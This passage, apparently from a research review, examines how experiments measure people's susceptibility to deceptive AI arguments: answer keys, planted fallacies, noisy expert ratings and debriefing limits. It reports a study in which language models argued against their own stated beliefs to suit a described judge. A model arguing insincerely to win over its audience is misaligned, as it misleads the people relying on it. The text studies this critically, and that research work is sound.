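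Participants became warier of a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers, which suggests that feedback affects whether short studies overstate or understate an assistant's influence. Short studies are therefore most likely to understate it on topics where users seldom learn that the assistant was wrong. But five conversations in one sitting are a poor model of a long relationship, in which the assistant may remember what a person has confided to it.

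People can also recover over time as they talk to friends, read the news and forget what they were told. A belief measured straight after a conversation may therefore be stronger than it is a month later. Short studies could overstate how long the effect of a single lie lasts, and could also understate the effect of repeated contact.

### Consent forms that announce deception

Jones and colleagues told participants on the consent form that the study needed some deception and that they would learn the details afterwards. People who ask a chatbot about a rash in everyday life get no such notice. The notice probably made participants more suspicious, in which case the study understates how often people would accept a lie outside it.

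The effect does not seem to be large, since most participants still followed the AI when it first disagreed with them. A vague notice may also make participants suspicious of the wrong thing, such as whether the adviser is human. Some participants may trust the AI more because a university is running the study. If an ethics committee allows it, researchers could measure the effect by randomly varying how precisely the form describes the deception.

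### Questions without an answer key

The questions are the hardest part of these experiments to make realistic. Every accuracy figure depends on an answer key, but people also want help with questions that have no agreed answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call these conceptual questions. Nobody can look up the answers, and there is no widely accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory.

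Research strategy raises the same difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success can be verified and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. It argues that fuzzy tasks are especially common in research on making AI safe, because researchers must infer from indirect tests how a model will behave once deployed. The people who most need protection from misleading arguments may therefore work on questions these experiments leave out.

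Using philosophy exam questions does not solve the problem. In *Arguing for the Truth?*, Mester had AI systems debate five philosophy questions from MMLU, which has an answer key. Such questions are mostly about what a philosopher held or what a term means, and seldom about whether the philosopher was right.

### Planting a flaw instead of a false conclusion

Experimenters can often tell that an argument is bad even when they do not know whether its conclusion is true. The argument might contain an invalid step, cite a study that does not exist, or change the meaning of a word partway through, which is called equivocation. False citations are the easiest of these to score, but catching them takes a search engine more than good judgment. Spotting equivocation tests reasoning more directly.

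Philosophers disagree about whether any moral rule applies to everyone. An AI could argue as follows:

1. What is right differs from one society to another, since some hold that it is right to burn the dead and others that it is right to bury them.
2. If what is right differs from one society to another, no moral rule applies to everyone.
3. Therefore, no moral rule applies to everyone.

In the first line, "what is right" means what people believe to be right, because the funeral customs show only beliefs. In the second line, it has to mean what really is right. If it means beliefs in both lines, the second line is unsupported, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the Earth. If it means what really is right in both, the first line assumes most of what the argument is supposed to prove. People on either side of the dispute can agree that the argument has this flaw, so experimenters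 can mark it as flawed without deciding whether its conclusion is true.

An honest control would support the same conclusion without the shift. Its premises could be that moral beliefs differ between societies, that the differences persist among well-informed people, and that the best explanation is that there are no universal rules to discover. This argument openly states the step that the planted version hides, though it doesn't prove the conclusion.

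Suppose a participant rejects the planted version. They may have noticed the shift, but they may also believe in universal rules and reject anything said against them, or they may distrust AI. To tell these apart, the experiment also needs arguments for the opposite conclusion. A flawed one might say that every society has some moral rule, so there must be some moral rule that every society has. (Every person has a mother, but nobody is everyone's mother.)

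| What the participant goes by | Flawed argument against universal rules | Honest argument against them | Flawed argument for them | Honest argument for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quality of the argument | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| An existing belief in universal rules | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Distrust of AI | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

("Accepts" means that the participant thinks the argument gives a good reason for its conclusion.)

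All three participants reject the planted argument, so rejecting it proves little by itself. Even the participant in the top row has shown only that they can catch this kind of mistake. They may still be wrong about morality, and they might not resist an AI that gave only good arguments for one side and left out the replies.

Both sides of a debate also have to recognise the flaw. According to a well-known argument, if the past and the laws of nature fix everything people do, nobody could have acted otherwise, and so nobody is responsible for anything. Philosophers disagree about whether "could" changes its meaning here, so marking the argument as flawed in an answer key would mean taking sides.

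### Scoring the reasons people give

Asking participants to explain what is wrong with an argument would be a stricter test than asking them to accept or reject it. Cooper and colleagues show that experts can agree closely on such explanations. They collected written positions and critiques of them, and specialists rated the critiques from 0 to 1. In one position, this argument is offered as a derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

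According to one critique, the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to another critique, the moral content is in the claim that all her beliefs are true, since this implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the correct one 0.95, 1 and 1.

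Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the strength of the mistaken critique at 0.9. A person could likewise reject the argument for the wrong reason, and a test that recorded only the rejection would count this as a success. Critiques like this one could also serve as planted deceptions, because they sound right and experts agree they fail.

In a less clear case, four raters scored the strength of a critique of approval voting (a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like) from 0.55 to 0.94. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. The researchers estimate that a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85 out of 100 because the human ratings are noisy.

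The index also tests models for logical consistency, and these tests could be adapted to people. For example, nobody should think two claims are more likely to both be true than one of them is to be true. If a conversation with an AI leads someone to think this, it has damaged their reasoning, whether or not the claims are true. But a careful deceiver could lead people to beliefs that are consistent but wrong, which these tests would miss.

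### How noisy an expert key can be

Experimenters could also use experts' favoured conclusions as the answer key. The *TASTE* data show how much noise this can introduce. Four of the ten researchers scored each of 135 AI-written proposals. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person.

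| Preferences used as the key | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% (estimated) |

Before any filtering, the experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, but it did when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards. The final benchmark kept only strongly confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of its pairs, and agreement on those pairs was 83%.

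A rough model shows what this noise would do to an experiment. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability k. Two experts then agree with probability

k² + (1 − k)².

Agreement of 77% implies that k is about 0.87, so the key would be wrong on roughly one pair in eight. If a safeguard improves people's judgments, then

measured gain = (2k − 1) × real gain.

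A real improvement of 20 points would be measured as 15. With the unfiltered preferences, k would be about 0.62 and the same improvement would be measured as 5 points, which a small study would probably miss. The model can overestimate the experts' accuracy, because experts who share a mistaken assumption agree more often than they are right.

Filtering also has a drawback, since it removes the close cases, where a misleading argument might do the most damage. Nor were all disagreements errors. Baig and colleagues attribute 21% of the disagreements to researchers weighing qualities such as importance and novelty differently. More careful reading would not remove those, though it might remove others. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that about ten minutes of reading and discussion per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion.

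### Using the model's own view

One common definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used this idea to study debates without an answer key. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. A model that later argued against its own answer was insincere in this sense.

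Before some debates, the models read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with them and then chose a side. They often argued for the described judge's view instead of their own, but seldom changed sides when they had no description. The actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model told to stay objective. All four debaters won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs.

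Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, in debates the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If the debaters and the judge had learned similar moral views in training, the judge would often already favour the sincere side, and the sincere debaters could have won without arguing better. In fact, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones clearer and more relevant.

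The method measures sincerity rather than truth, so it would count a model as honest if it sincerely held a bad moral view and as deceptive if it reluctantly defended a good one. The study had no human judges, so it does not show whether people can tell honest arguments from deceptive ones.

### Moral dilemmas with a simulated AI

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 participants in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railcar that would kill five people. A control group answered without advice. The others first heard answers from actors posing as fellow participants, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that also gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The supposed AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. The advice contradicted the control group's typical answer on 12 of the dilemmas.

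The researchers measured conformity by the distance between each person's ratings and a set of "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority, and the last two did not differ significantly. People also seemed to mean what they said to the AI. When the AI gave reasons, their spoken and written answers differed only 2.6% of the time, compared with 56% in the group with human actors, where many people agreed aloud but disagreed in writing.

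These results suggest that a short justification makes moral advice from an AI more influential, but the paper leaves important points unclear. It says the predicted answers came from the control group, which would make a small distance a sign of independence. Presumably they were instead the scripted answers, which were chosen to oppose that group's. The methods section describes the scripted answers as based on moral duties, but one sample justification is about saving more lives, and the discussion says the AI made people more utilitarian. Each group also had only about 41 people, and no participant recorded a judgment before hearing the advice.

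The larger problem is how the experiment defines a mistake. The answer key is what a control group usually said, and a sample from another country might have produced a different key. Venerina and colleagues refer to "erroneous judgments", but someone who changes their mind about the man on the bridge after hearing a reason may have been misled or may have learned something, so the experiment measures only influence. To test resistance to deception, the researchers could have the AI defend the same verdict with a sound reason for some people and a planted fallacy for others.

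### Deceptions that researchers may not test

Ethics committees generally allow researchers to deceive participants only if the risk is small and they explain the deception afterwards. Researchers can therefore plant a false health claim and correct it minutes later, but they cannot let an AI talk people out of taking their medicine. Instead, they use invented supplements, imaginary investments and posts that nobody publishes. People might check more carefully when their own health or savings are at risk, so these substitutes could make deception look easier than it is.

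Debriefing participants promptly also makes it hard to study how long a deception lasts. To learn whether a false belief lasts a month, researchers would have to leave people misled for a month. Costello and colleagues corrected participants before letting them leave, so their experiments could not show how the false beliefs would have developed without a correction.

The rules and the usual screening also affect who takes part. Venerina and colleagues tested only people with no history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. People who are isolated or unwell may be most at risk from a manipulative AI companion, but they are among the least likely to be included in an experiment on one.

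Debriefing works less well when, unlike in a quiz, there are no correct answers to give participants. After a moral dilemma, for example, the experimenter can reveal that the AI was a recording but cannot tell participants which of their views to take back.
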